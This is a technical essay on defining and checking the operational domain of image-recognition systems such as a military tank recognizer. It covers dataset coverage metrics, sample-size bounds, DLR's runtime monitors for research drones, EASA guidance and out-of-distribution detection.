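Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, reports results for ATRNet-STAR that don't fit that dataset, though they seem to show the same problem. A network scores 93% on MSTAR and 41% on ATRNet-STAR, which Milligan describes as showing the same vehicles off-center and rotated. The ATRNet-STAR results cover the T-72, the T-62 and other military vehicles, but the 40 vehicles in Liu and colleagues' dataset are all civilian cars, buses, trucks and special vehicles. Milligan also credits the collection to a 2020 US Air Force report, although the Chinese team gathered its images between 2023 and 2024.

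The two tables of results don't match each other either. The 93% covers seven categories and the 41% covers ten, four of which, including the T-72, are missing from the first list. A network trained only on the seven could not have identified those four. The ten categories are the same ten as in the standard MSTAR test, so the 41% may come from altered MSTAR images, but that is a guess. Milligan's warning that MSTAR scores exaggerate how well recognizers will work elsewhere is sound. Shaya's results and those of Liu and colleagues support it much better than the 41%, which can't be relied on as a result on ATRNet-STAR.

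### Recognizers that keep learning in use

If no training collection covers every condition, a recognizer could keep learning after the army starts using it. The Air Force Research Laboratory released AdaptSAPS in 2003 to encourage research on this. AdaptSAPS is a set of programs that feeds MSTAR images to a recognizer one at a time, records its answer and confidence, and then supplies the right answer so the recognizer can update itself.

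Wise and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow starting point. The recognizer first learns from 72 images of a single T-72, number 132, at a depression angle of 17 degrees, and 72 images of plain natural ground such as grass or forest canopy. It then goes through ten "missions" of 120 images each, ranging from similar tanks on similar ground to a mix of several kinds of combat vehicle with small buildings, trucks and a bulldozer. All the missions use depression angles of 15 to 17 degrees, so even the hardest leaves out the large changes of angle that were so damaging in ATRNet-STAR.

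The score combines calibration with the ability to tell targets from everything else:

score = (E + (1 − D)) / 2

E is the typical gap between the recognizer's stated probabilities and the actual share of targets, measured over five groups of images. D is the chance that a randomly chosen target gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-target. Lower scores are better. An E of 0.2 and a D of 0.9 give a score of 0.15. Wise and colleagues recommend scoring each quarter of a mission separately to see whether the recognizer is improving. But a quarter has only 30 images, or six per group. If half the images in a group should be targets, chance typically moves the measured share by about 20 percentage points, so an apparent improvement can easily be luck.

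A test result applies only to the version of the recognizer that was tested. If the tank recognizer updates itself after every picture, then after 500 pictures people are relying on a version 500 updates away from the one that scored 95%. Testing the recognizer on each picture before updating it, as AdaptSAPS does, is fair, but it tests each version on only one picture. A margin of error of one percentage point requires 1,900 pictures, so the team would be measuring the average accuracy of 1,900 different versions.

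An error rate averaged over all pictures so far can hide a recent failure. Suppose the recognizer gets 4% of its first 1,000 pictures wrong, and then a bad update raises its error rate to 20% for the next 100. The overall error rate is still only about 5.5%.

The corrections may be wrong as well. AdaptSAPS assumes that human analysts always give the recognizer correct answers, which Wise and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Missed tanks are a particular danger if analysts check only flagged pictures and the system treats every other picture as empty. In the earlier invented example, where software flagged 30 of 100 tanks in snow, the other 70 would be used to train it as examples of pictures without tanks.

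Learning about new conditions can also worsen performance in old ones. A recognizer that adjusts to snow may get worse on summer grass, and its users won't notice until summer. A researcher could test for this in AdaptSAPS by rerunning the first mission after the tenth.

New training data is still worth using. Real infrared images from the new location doubled Eker and colleagues' score on VTUAV. It is safer to train a copy of the recognizer on such images while people keep using the last tested version. Before the copy replaces that version, the team tests it on held-out images from every condition in the domain, old and new.

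A team that needs updates in the field could instead test the updating procedure. It would run the procedure from the start on many recorded missions, with realistic mistakes in the corrections, and measure the error rate after, say, 100 updates each time. The result would support a claim about recognizers updated with 100 pictures on missions like those. It wouldn't cover recognizers updated more than 100 times, or missions in weather missing from the recordings.

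## Counting which conditions the data cover: aircraft in satellite images

A list of conditions, like the one for the MSTAR radar images, doesn't show which conditions occur together. A collection can include pictures taken in snow and pictures taken at dusk but none taken in snow at dusk. Researchers at Virginia Tech and NIST count the combinations of conditions in a collection to estimate a recognizer's "operating envelope", their term for its operational domain. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, the page for their joint project, argues that developers have to measure the conditions in their test data before they can show that a test covers the real world.

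The method comes from ordinary software testing. Most software faults can be triggered by just two to four particular settings occurring together, according to Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*. Testers who try every pair or triple of settings can therefore find most faults without trying every full combination. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, give two examples from vehicles. In one, a camera missed a white truck against a bright sky, a failure that involved two conditions. In the other, rain, the direction of the sun and the shifting angle of the car together made the sensors miss signs, lane markings and pedestrians. Nobody has shown, however, that recognizers fail mostly through pairs and triples of conditions, as software does.

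### Pairs of conditions in the tank photographs

Suppose the tank team lists four factors:

- light: day, dusk or night
- weather: clear, rain, fog or snowfall
- ground: grass, bare soil or gravel
- background: woods, hills or buildings

Light, weather, ground and background have 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 full combinations. They also have 63 pairs of values from different factors: 12 each for light and weather, weather and ground, and weather and background, and 9 each for light and ground, light and background, and ground and background.

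Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define t-way coverage as

coverage = combinations of t values present in the data / possible combinations of t values

where each of the t values belongs to a different factor. Suppose the team has photographed tanks on all three kinds of ground and against all three backgrounds, but only on clear days. Its pictures then contain 9 of the 108 full combinations and 22 of the 63 pairs. The 22 are the single pair "day, clear", three pairs each for day with ground, day with background, clear with ground and clear with background, and all nine pairs of ground and background.

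A second measure compares two collections. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced it to help predict how a model trained on one collection will perform on another:

set-difference coverage = combinations met in use but absent from training / combinations met in use

Despite the name, a high value is bad. If the team uses its recognizer on clear nights, with the same kinds of ground and background, there are again 22 pairs. Seven of them are new: night with clear weather, night with each kind of ground, and night with each background. The results depend heavily on the choice of t.

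| Values per combination (t) | Possible | In the clear-day pictures | Met on clear nights but unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 8 (62%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| 2 | 63 | 22 (35%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |
| 3 | 135 | 24 (18%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| 4 | 108 | 9 (8%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |

Every night picture is unfamiliar to the recognizer, because three of the six pairs in it are new. The 32% is therefore not the share of night pictures that are unfamiliar. It isn't an error rate either.

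Covering every pair takes less work than the number 63 suggests, because each picture covers six at once. The twelve outings below are enough.

| Weather | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | grass, woods | soil, buildings | gravel, hills |
| Rain | soil, hills | gravel, woods | grass, buildings |
| Fog | gravel, buildings | grass, hills | soil, woods |
| Snowfall | grass, woods | soil, hills | gravel, buildings |

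The saving grows as the list of factors gets longer. Lanus and Freeman (2025) note in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that the number of tests needed rises only with the logarithm of the number of factors. But even if the team covered every pair, it would still be missing 96 of the 108 full combinations, such as a foggy night on grass in front of woods.

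### Choices that change the percentage

The team has to decide whether to count the label, "tank" or "no tank", as a factor. The photographs in the old tank story cover both kinds of weather but only two of the four possible pairs of weather and label, so a team that counted weather alone would miss the gap. Counting the label too is an easy way to find confounding, provided somebody has recorded the weather.

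Measured quantities such as range and visibility are continuous, so the team must divide them into bins. Wider bins make the same pictures appear to cover more of the conditions. If the team merges rain, fog and snowfall into "bad weather", the number of possible pairs falls from 63 to 45, and the coverage of its clear-day pictures rises from 35% to 49%. Users choose the bins themselves in *CODEX*, a free program from the Virginia Tech National Security Institute that calculates both measures.

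Users can also remove impossible combinations from the count. For example, the team might add the sun's position as a fifth factor, with the values "in front of the camera", "behind the camera" and "below the horizon", and define dusk as the time just after sunset. The number of pairs then rises to 102, but five of them can't occur, such as night with the sun in front of the camera. If those five stay in the count, a collection with every possible pair scores only 95%, and a reader can't tell whether the other 5% are impossible or just missing. But rare combinations should stay in. If the team deletes "fog at dusk" because it seldom sees any, its coverage rises without any further testing of the recognizer in fog at dusk.

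For these reasons the list of missing combinations is more useful than the percentage. Two teams that both report 80% may have used different factors and bins.

### Southern and Northern California

The best-known use of these measures is on satellite pictures of California, where the task was to tell whether a picture contains an aircraft. Kuhn and colleagues report 21,151 pictures from the south of the state and 10,849 from the north. A model trained on the southern pictures lost accuracy on the northern ones, but a model trained on the smaller northern collection lost no accuracy on the southern pictures.

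Coverage may explain this. The southern collection had twice as many pictures as the northern one but less variety. According to Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in slides also titled *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, the northern pictures contain 98% of the pairs found in the south, while the southern pictures contain only 88% of those found in the north. Set-difference coverage is thus 2% for the move south and 12% for the move north.

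This is a single comparison with two possible outcomes, so a coin toss would have had an even chance of picking the right direction. The measure also didn't estimate how much accuracy the model would lose. It's reasonable to treat a gap of 12% as a warning to test the model before use, but a gap of 2% doesn't justify skipping the test.

### Withholding conditions from RarePlanes

Before counting combinations, a team has to decide which factors to include. Including a factor that doesn't affect the recognizer adds combinations that the data don't need to cover, while omitting a factor that does affect it makes coverage look better than it is. The Virginia Tech group tested five factors on RarePlanes, a public collection of satellite images in which people have marked the aircraft.

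As Lanus and Freeman describe it, the group built a test set containing every combination under study. It then built a training set that left out one combination, trained a model from scratch, and scored the model separately on test pictures with and without the missing combination. It repeated this for every other combination, keeping the size of the training set and all the settings constant. If leaving out a condition changed the model's performance on that condition by more than chance would explain, the group counted the factor as important.

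The table gives the p-values from the slides. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if leaving out the condition had no effect. Precision is again the share of reports that are right, and recall is the share of aircraft the model finds.

| Factor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biome (desert, forest and so on) | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
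| Resolution of the picture | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Largest angle away from straight down | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, biome, hour of day and resolution affected both scores, season affected only recall, and viewing angle affected neither. But with five factors tested, one p-value can easily fall below 0.05 by chance. At a stricter threshold of 0.01, which allows for the five tests, only biome and hour of day remain significant.

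The hour-of-day result is the most relevant to the tank team because it shows that the time of a picture can matter even among satellite pictures taken in daylight. The viewing-angle result shouldn't reassure anyone about tanks, because all of these pictures were taken from above by satellite, whereas the view changed from slanting to overhead for the Air Force's missile recognizer. A high p-value also means only that the test didn't detect an effect.

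P-values don't measure how much accuracy changed, either. A small loss measured on many pictures can have a lower p-value than a large loss measured on few. An engineer needs to know the size of the loss to set a limit on use.

The procedure recreates the tank team's situation by training a model without a condition and then using it in that condition. The group could do this only because it had pictures of the missing condition for the test. The tank team can find out whether gravel matters by leaving its gravel photographs out of the training set, but it needs to photograph some tanks at night before it can find out whether night matters.

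### Familiar combinations that the network still gets wrong

Cody and colleagues tested how well coverage predicts errors on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each picture by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and which of 25 groups a second network assigned it to based on general appearance.

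| Rotation | Pairs absent from training | Accuracy, all pictures | Only familiar pairs | At least one new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7% | 95% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 5% | 75% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 10% | 44% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 7% | 27% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 7% | 20% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 9% | 17% | 21% | 9% |

Pictures with a new pair were harder at every angle, so counting pairs is a good way to find difficult test pictures, but it doesn't reliably identify easy ones. At 90 degrees, the network was right on only 21% of the pictures in which every pair was familiar. Only the rotation had changed, and rotation wasn't among the factors used to count pairs.

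The share of new pairs also stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Cody and colleagues do report the reverse measure, the share of training pairs absent from the rotated pictures, which rises from 4% to 28% as accuracy falls. That measure would be hard to use as a warning. If the tank team trained a recognizer on all 63 pairs and then used it only on clear days, 41 of those pairs (65%) would be absent during use, even though no new pairs would appear.

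Even this relationship disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the fourth factor, general appearance, because rotation hardly changes the other three. Cody and Freeman later tested six sets of tabular data, on subjects such as wine and breast cancer, and found that how well coverage predicted errors depended mainly on the data set.

Coverage counts only the factors that someone has listed. The tank team's four factors leave out range, camouflage netting and dirt on the lens, any of which could make a recognizer fail on a picture that counts as fully covered. A monitor that compares the images directly can sometimes detect an unlisted factor.

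### How many pictures each combination needs

Both measures count a combination as present if the data contain one picture of it, but a single picture can't support an error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n independent pictures all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a perfect score:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

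For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the system makes no errors in 300 pictures, its error rate is probably no higher than 1%. The exact equation gives 299 pictures. With p = 5%, the same equation gives the 59 tanks in a row that Harley, Kanal and Randall required in 1968. If the system makes one error, the 1% limit requires 473 pictures instead of 299.

The number of pictures needed is a strong practical argument for a narrow domain. The tank team needs 2,700 pictures of tanks to bound the miss rate at 1% in each of the nine clear-day combinations. For all 108 combinations it needs 32,400, plus as many again without tanks to put the same bound on false alarms.

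A recognizer's miss rate also has to be well below 1% for it to pass reliably. One that misses 0.5% of tanks has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 pictures without a miss. The team's recognizer, with its invented daytime miss rate of 6%, would almost certainly fail. The team could still make a weaker claim for it. If it missed 18 tanks in 300 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would be about 4% to 9%.

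Testing many combinations also means that some may pass by luck. If the true miss rate were 1% in all 108, about five would pass this way. A team that writes only the passing combinations into its domain should therefore test them again with new pictures.

The team could save effort by spreading 300 night pictures over the nine combinations of ground and background. A perfect score would put an upper limit of 1% on the average miss rate on clear nights, for that mix of places. Each combination would have only about 33 pictures, so the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 9%.

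All of this assumes independent pictures, and the frames of a video are not independent, because a recognizer that misses a tank in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent pictures as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the total number of frames, m is the number per clip, and r says how closely results within a clip agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). Ten clips of 30 frames with an r of 0.5 are worth about 19 independent pictures. A perfect score on all 300 frames then bounds the miss rate at about 15%, not 1%.

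Still pictures can also share the same sun and weather. In *RarePlanes*, Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues (2020) describe 253 satellite scenes of 112 places, with 14,700 hand-marked aircraft. In *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models*, Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025) count 8,525 images and 25,205 planes in the same collection, probably because they used smaller, partly overlapping pieces of the scenes. That is about 34 pieces per scene. All the pieces of a scene have the same sun and weather, so the number of scenes matters more than the number of pieces for a claim about weather.

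Keeping all the frames from one flight together, in either the training set or the test set, avoids the inflated scores of a random split, but it can leave one set without a condition that the other covers. If only one flight encountered snow, either the training set or the test set will have no snow.

### Which pictures to add

Collecting pictures of a missing combination of conditions often helps. Lanus and Freeman report that when researchers retrained a model with a few pictures from the place where they wanted to use it, pictures chosen to fill gaps in coverage improved accuracy more than the same number chosen at random.

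The results for digits were less clear. When Cody and colleagues retrained their network only on rotated digits with new pairs, its average accuracy didn't improve, and mixing 50 or 100 of these into a random sample made the result worse. They suspect that such pictures are odd cases that distort what the network learns. Drawing extra pictures from every group in which a new pair had appeared did help. For the tank team, this suggests photographing ordinary night scenes as well as the strangest ones.

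Flowers and colleagues studied the balance between snow and other weather in RarePlanes, where many of the planes are white and so harder to see against snow. They began with 100 pictures, added 50 at a time, and compared several rules for choosing each batch. Up to 250 pictures, the choice of rule made little difference. After that, adding only snow pictures gave much worse results than any other rule, and the gap widened until the snow pictures ran out. Batches with no snow, 10% snow or 50% snow gave roughly equal scores.

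Those scores cover snowy and snow-free pictures together. Only about a tenth of the collection shows snow, so if the test set had the same mix, a detector could do badly in snow and still get a good score. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the best training mix for a detector that has to work in snow. There were only three runs, each of which took about a month on a shared supercomputer.

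Flowers and colleagues also offer a method for choosing the next batch. It trains the detector on many subsets with different amounts of snow, fits a curve to the scores and picks the mix with the best predicted score. The method performed about as well as the best fixed rules, without requiring anyone to choose a percentage in advance. But it can't estimate the value of a condition absent from the data, so the tank team couldn't use it to decide how many night pictures to take until they already had a fair number.

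A collection with 9,950 day pictures and 50 night ones can have the same coverage as one with 5,000 of each, but a recognizer learns from repetition, and the first collection would give it far fewer night examples. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined such imbalances in a pilot study on one public dataset. As the data became more uneven, performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose. Standard methods for ranking the importance of features didn't predict which imbalances would affect performance, and adding more data didn't necessarily remove the effects.

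The study used several older learning algorithms, not the large image networks that a tank team would probably choose, so its results may not apply to them. If they do, the team can't assume that doubling its collection will fix a weakness at night, even if the number of night pictures also doubles. It would have to measure the night miss rate again after each addition.

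## A written domain checked by software: German research drones

A team that knows which conditions its test pictures cover still needs a way to notice when the system leaves those conditions. A pilot or soldier can watch for this, but usually has other work to do. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have built a drone runtime monitor that compares sensor readings with a written list of limits.

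### From a planned landing to a list of limits

DLR's main test case is an air taxi that lands by itself. A neural network searches pictures from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing pad, so that the aircraft can abort the landing. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested this with a six-rotor drone as the air taxi and mannequins as the people. They wrote one list of conditions for the aircraft and a narrower one for the network.

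| Condition | Aircraft | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0–100 m | 20–50 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s |
| Camera angle from straight down | up to 45° | up to 10° |
| Place | Cochstedt airfield | four overlapping zones on the airfield |
| Light | daylight | not listed |
| Weather | good | not listed |

They based the network's limits on its training images and on their own judgement. When the drone is above 50 metres, a person covers too few pixels. High speed blurs the picture, and tilting the camera changes a person's outline. Limiting where the drone flies indirectly controls the background, which is uniform on the airfield but includes trees, cars and houses outside it.

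The 20-metre minimum is awkward for a landing system because the network is outside its domain for the last 20 metres of the descent. If a person walks onto the pad during that time, the pilot has to deal with it. Writing the list at least lets the designers see this before anyone flies.

### Turning the list into rules

Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, describe how they convert such a list into software:

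1. Engineers describe the intended operation in plain language, including the system, its surroundings and the procedures.
2. They enter everything relevant into a modelling tool as a tree, with branches for the environment (such as rainfall and illumination), fixed objects (such as landing pads and trees) and moving objects (such as the drone). Each item has a permitted range.
3. They select narrower ranges for the network, and the tool exports them as a text file that both people and programs can read.
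4. A script turns each limit into a rule in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of readings.
5. Someone matches each name in the list to a column in the drone's flight log.

RTLola comes from the German research center CISPA. According to *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025), engineers have used it on DLR's research drones and on electric aircraft made by Volocopter. The same rules can check a log after a flight or run on board during one. In simplified form, a rule for maximum height looks like this:

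```
input alt: Float64
trigger alt > 230.0 "too high"
```

The first line declares a reading called "alt", and the second issues a warning whenever that reading exceeds 230.

The list gives the maximum height as 50 metres, but the log records height above sea level, so the rule has to add the elevation of the ground, here about 180 metres. The log also uses millimetres. If someone forgot to convert them, the software would compare a reading of 210,000 with a limit of 230 and issue a warning on every line, which people would soon notice. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a speed limit of 10,000 millimetres per second, compared with readings in metres per second, would never produce a warning. Since people still do this matching by hand, it makes sense to test every rule on a log that is known to break it.

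### Violations in the logs

DLR did something similar in a flight simulator, using a Boeing 737 with a network that detects other aircraft. The domain covered altitudes of 10,000 to 15,000 feet, speeds of 300 to 430 miles an hour, and no more than 10 degrees of pitch or roll. A script changed the autopilot's targets to push the aircraft outside these limits, and the team used the logs, recorded every 200 milliseconds, to confirm that the monitoring worked.

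Checking the log of a real drone flight against the rules also revealed a height violation. This isn't surprising, because a drone taking off from the ground starts every flight below 20 metres. A useful rule would apply only while someone is relying on the network.

These log checks show that the software can detect a broken limit, but not that the network gets worse outside the limits. Flight tests by Torens and colleagues provide evidence that it does. They flew the drone along the same route twelve times in October 2022 and deliberately broke at least one limit on six of the flights, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They then labeled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 objects to detect.

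| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 74% | 51% |
| Inside the network's limits | 96% | 87% |

The paper doesn't report how many of the mannequins were in images inside the limits. If half were, the network found only about 15% of the others.

These results are good evidence that the limits are useful, but weak evidence that they are set at the right values. Most of the violations were large, so the results provide little evidence about flying at 55 metres, just above the maximum. The network also missed 13% of the mannequins inside the limits, which is a lot for a system meant to avoid landing on people. The drone can hover and examine up to 15 images a second, but consecutive frames are far from independent, so a person missed in one is more likely to be missed in the next.

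The monitor wasn't connected to the autopilot. When the drone broke a limit, the software marked the network's detections as untrustworthy and left the pilot to decide whether to abort. The design includes a warning light and a count of the images rejected in the last 30 seconds to help with that decision.

### What the monitor could not observe

None of the network's four limits covers light or weather. A flight at dusk, at 40 metres and 5 metres a second with the camera pointing straight down, would have satisfied all four. The people who chose when to fly were responsible for keeping to daylight and good weather.

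Some conditions are also hard to measure. In their work on flight logs, Torens and colleagues mention cloudiness and the amount of rain, for which a drone might need outside weather reports. Another option is to define a condition by what sensors can measure, such as calling rain "light" when drop size and rate of rainfall are both below set values. If the aircraft has no suitable sensor, or the sensor fails, nobody can tell whether the network is inside its domain, and Torens and colleagues conclude that the network then can't be used safely.

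The last of the twelve flights exposed a different gap. The team blurred the picture by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens, then flew at a permitted height (40 metres), speed (5 metres a second) and camera angle (straight down). A separate check of the images did reveal the problem, but only through one of the four properties it measured. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a stand-in for contrast) were about the same as on other flights, but the share of the picture made up of edges was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. That difference is very clear, although the team tried only one kind of blur.

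*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) raises a more general objection to written domains. Engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the conditions in which a system will work, so it is odd to expect them to write those conditions down. Any list will indeed be incomplete. But engineers can set a maximum height without fully describing how people look from above, and the flight tests suggest that even a short list can exclude many of the worst errors.

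### What the European regulator asks for

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sets out what it expects of machine learning in a concept paper. The latest final version is Issue 02, from March 2024. EASA released a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 (EASA 2026). The proposal adds other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and systems that operate with no person present. Comments closed on August 12, and EASA still called it a proposal in a paper for a September conference. The agency is also preparing formal rules, and published a first set of proposed specifications in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

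Issue 02 uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "operational design domain" for the part that uses machine learning. Torens and colleagues quote its main requirements. The developer has to list the operating parameters of the learned part and trace them to those of the whole system where possible. The domain has to include each parameter's range and distribution of values. Suppose the tank team tested its recognizer at 200 to 1,000 metres, but took 95% of the pictures at less than 300 metres. A tank at 900 metres is within the tested range, but a day of tanks at that distance doesn't match the distribution.

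The domain also has to account for links between parameters. For the tank recognizer, the greatest usable range depends on visibility. Christensen and colleagues argue that experts can often guess the limits of single parameters but find such links almost impossible to define in advance. Their alternative is to build the domain from recorded conditions. Each recorded condition i gives any new condition x a score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which is higher the more similar the two are. The software combines the scores as

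α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x)), multiplied over all recorded conditions i

and treats x as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a set threshold. Two recorded conditions that each give a score of 0.5 produce a total of 0.75. This is a good way to avoid permitting combinations that nobody has recorded, such as long range in poor visibility. But it only describes where the data are, so the team would still have to measure the recognizer's accuracy there.

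According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA requires developers to show that their data are representative and that their testing covers the whole domain without safety gaps. EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking how much data each one contains. If the tank team divided sun height, light, visibility, range and camera tilt into three bands each, it would have 3⁵ = 243 boxes. At 300 error-free pictures per box, as in the earlier calculation for a 1% miss rate, it would need 72,900 pictures of tanks.

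During use, the system must be able to check whether its inputs are within the specified ranges and distributions, and whether its outputs and confidence are within their limits. It must warn the user about unsafe conditions early enough for them to act, and record what happened. Where extra protection is needed, EASA expects a way to disable the learned part and a backup that can take over.

These objectives leave much of the method for developers to work out. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from DLR, says that EASA gives limited guidance on how to derive the network's domain from the intended operation.

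### A rule for the tank recognizer

The tank team could write its own domain the same way, allowing the recognizer to run only while every limit is met. The limits below are invented.

| Condition | Limit | Measurement | If the reading is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | at least 10° above the horizon | calculated from the time and GPS position | use the last known position; switch off if the time is unreliable |
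| Light | at least 5,000 lux | light meter next to the camera | switch off after 10 seconds |
| Visibility | at least 10 km | sensor that measures how strongly the air scatters light | switch off after 1 minute |
| Rain and snowfall | none in the last 30 minutes | precipitation sensor | switch off after 1 minute |
| Ground | open grassland without snow | GPS position on a map; operator checks for snow every hour | switch off |
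| Range | 200–1,000 m | laser rangefinder | treat the answer as untested |
| Viewing angle | within 5° of level, from at most 3 m above the ground | tilt sensor and a mast of fixed height | switch off |
| Camera and software | same camera model, lens, settings and recognizer version as in the tests | identification codes read at start-up | do not start |

An old GPS position is good enough for calculating the sun's height, because moving 100 kilometres changes the result by less than 1 degree, but not for deciding whether a moving vehicle is still on grassland.

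The range limit is hard to apply because an operator can point the laser at a tank that the recognizer has reported, but not at one it has missed. Before relying on a "no tank" result, the operator has to find out how far away the visible ground is, for example by measuring the distance to a fence or a row of trees. Anything more than 1,000 metres away counts as unsearched. The visibility sensor is also limited, because it measures only the air around it and can miss a bank of fog 800 metres away.

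The RTLola rule for height compares each reading with the limit as it arrives. A similar rule for light would issue no warning if the light meter stopped sending readings, because there would be nothing to compare. The team therefore needs a second rule that counts the readings from the last 10 seconds and switches the recognizer off if there are none. A frozen meter is harder to detect because it keeps sending the same value. Outdoor light normally fluctuates, so if the reading stays at exactly 8,214 lux for ten minutes, the meter is probably broken.

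The recognizer could often be off unnecessarily because a check lacks a valid reading. If each of the eight checks has a valid reading 98% of the time, and they fail independently, all eight are valid only 85% of the time (0.98⁸). Fitting two of each sensor would raise this to about 99.7%, if the spares also fail independently. Letting the recognizer run without a reading would be a mistake, because sensors are likely to fail in heavy rain or extreme cold, when the reading matters most.

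### Margins and switching

A limit needs a margin partly because instruments are inaccurate. If the visibility sensor can read up to 10% too high, a reading of 10 kilometres could mean a true visibility of only 9.1 kilometres. To ensure a true visibility of at least 10 kilometres, the team should require a reading of at least 11.

People also need time to take over. At a latitude of 50 degrees, the evening sun sinks as much as 1 degree every six minutes. If a soldier needs ten minutes to get into position, the warning should come when the sun is at about 12 degrees, not at 10. DLR's list for the drone has warning limits at 25 and 45 metres, 5 metres inside the real ones. The pilot of a drone climbing at 2 metres a second would have 2.5 seconds of warning before it reached 50 metres, which is probably too little for a person but may be enough for an autopilot. Torens and colleagues note that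 the industry standard for such monitors lets the designer decide where to place these boundaries.

A margin can't make up for missing tests. If the team has no test pictures with the sun below 15 degrees, a limit of 10 degrees would allow use in untested conditions, however accurate the clock.

A single limit can also make the recognizer switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose clouds are passing and the light meter reads 5,300, 4,900, 5,200, 4,800 and then 5,400 lux. With a single limit of 5,000 lux, the recognizer switches four times in five readings. An operator might mistake a blank screen for an empty field, or start to ignore the warnings. Two of DLR's test flights were planned at exactly 20 metres, the network's minimum height, so a small gust could have taken the drone across the limit and back.

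The usual solution is to use different limits for switching off and on. The tank recognizer could switch off as soon as the light falls below 5,000 lux, and switch on again only after ten minutes above 6,000 lux. In the example, it would switch off once and stay off. The delay would leave it off for some minutes in acceptable light, but the team can accept that if a person is already watching the field. For aircraft, Torens and colleagues leave open whether a learned system should be allowed to restart after it has left its domain. A permanent shutdown is simpler to check, but it would make a system that often meets unfamiliar conditions rarely available.

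### Why not ask the recognizer whether it is dark

A light meter is a more reliable check on conditions than the recognizer, because the meter's maker can test it at every level of light from noon to midnight. Using the recognizer's own pictures to decide whether conditions are suitable would be cheaper, but nobody has tested how well the recognizer detects darkness, and its confidence is a poor guide, as in the earlier invented example.

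A longer exposure may also hide the change by making a picture taken at dusk as bright on average as one taken at noon. The camera's settings don't affect a clock or a light meter.

The monitor has to run on hardware independent of the recognizer's. In DLR's tests, the network and the monitor ran on the same onboard computer, so a crash could have stopped both. Torens and colleagues left independent hardware out of their study, though it matters for certification. The tank team could run the monitor on a small separate computer that sends a permission signal every second, and have the screen hide the recognizer's answers whenever the signal stops, whether because night has fallen or because the monitor has crashed.

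Independent instruments can't detect everything that spoils a picture. The tank team's clock, light meter and visibility sensor would all give normal readings if tape or mud covered the camera lens, so the team also needs a check on the images themselves.

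## Detecting unfamiliar conditions from the images themselves

Engineers can add a runtime monitor to detect a muddy lens, slipping focus or smoke in front of a distant tank. The monitor examines each picture and rejects those too unlike the training pictures, a method researchers call out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists other causes of unfamiliar pictures, such as a camera mounting that wears and starts to vibrate, or more fog than the designers planned for.

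### What a monitor gains and what it costs

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the tank recognizer processes 1,000 images, 300 of them outside its domain. It gets 5% of the images inside its domain wrong and 60% of those outside it. A monitor rejects 90% of the images outside the domain but also wrongly rejects 10% of those inside it.

| | Images | Errors | Images accepted | Errors accepted |
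|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | 700 | 35 | 630 | 31.5 |
| Outside the domain | 300 | 180 | 30 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 215 | 660 | 49.5 |

The error rate falls from 21.5% to 7.5%, but a person now has to handle a third of the images. The 30 accepted images from outside the tested conditions are under 5% of all accepted images but cause more than a third of the remaining errors.

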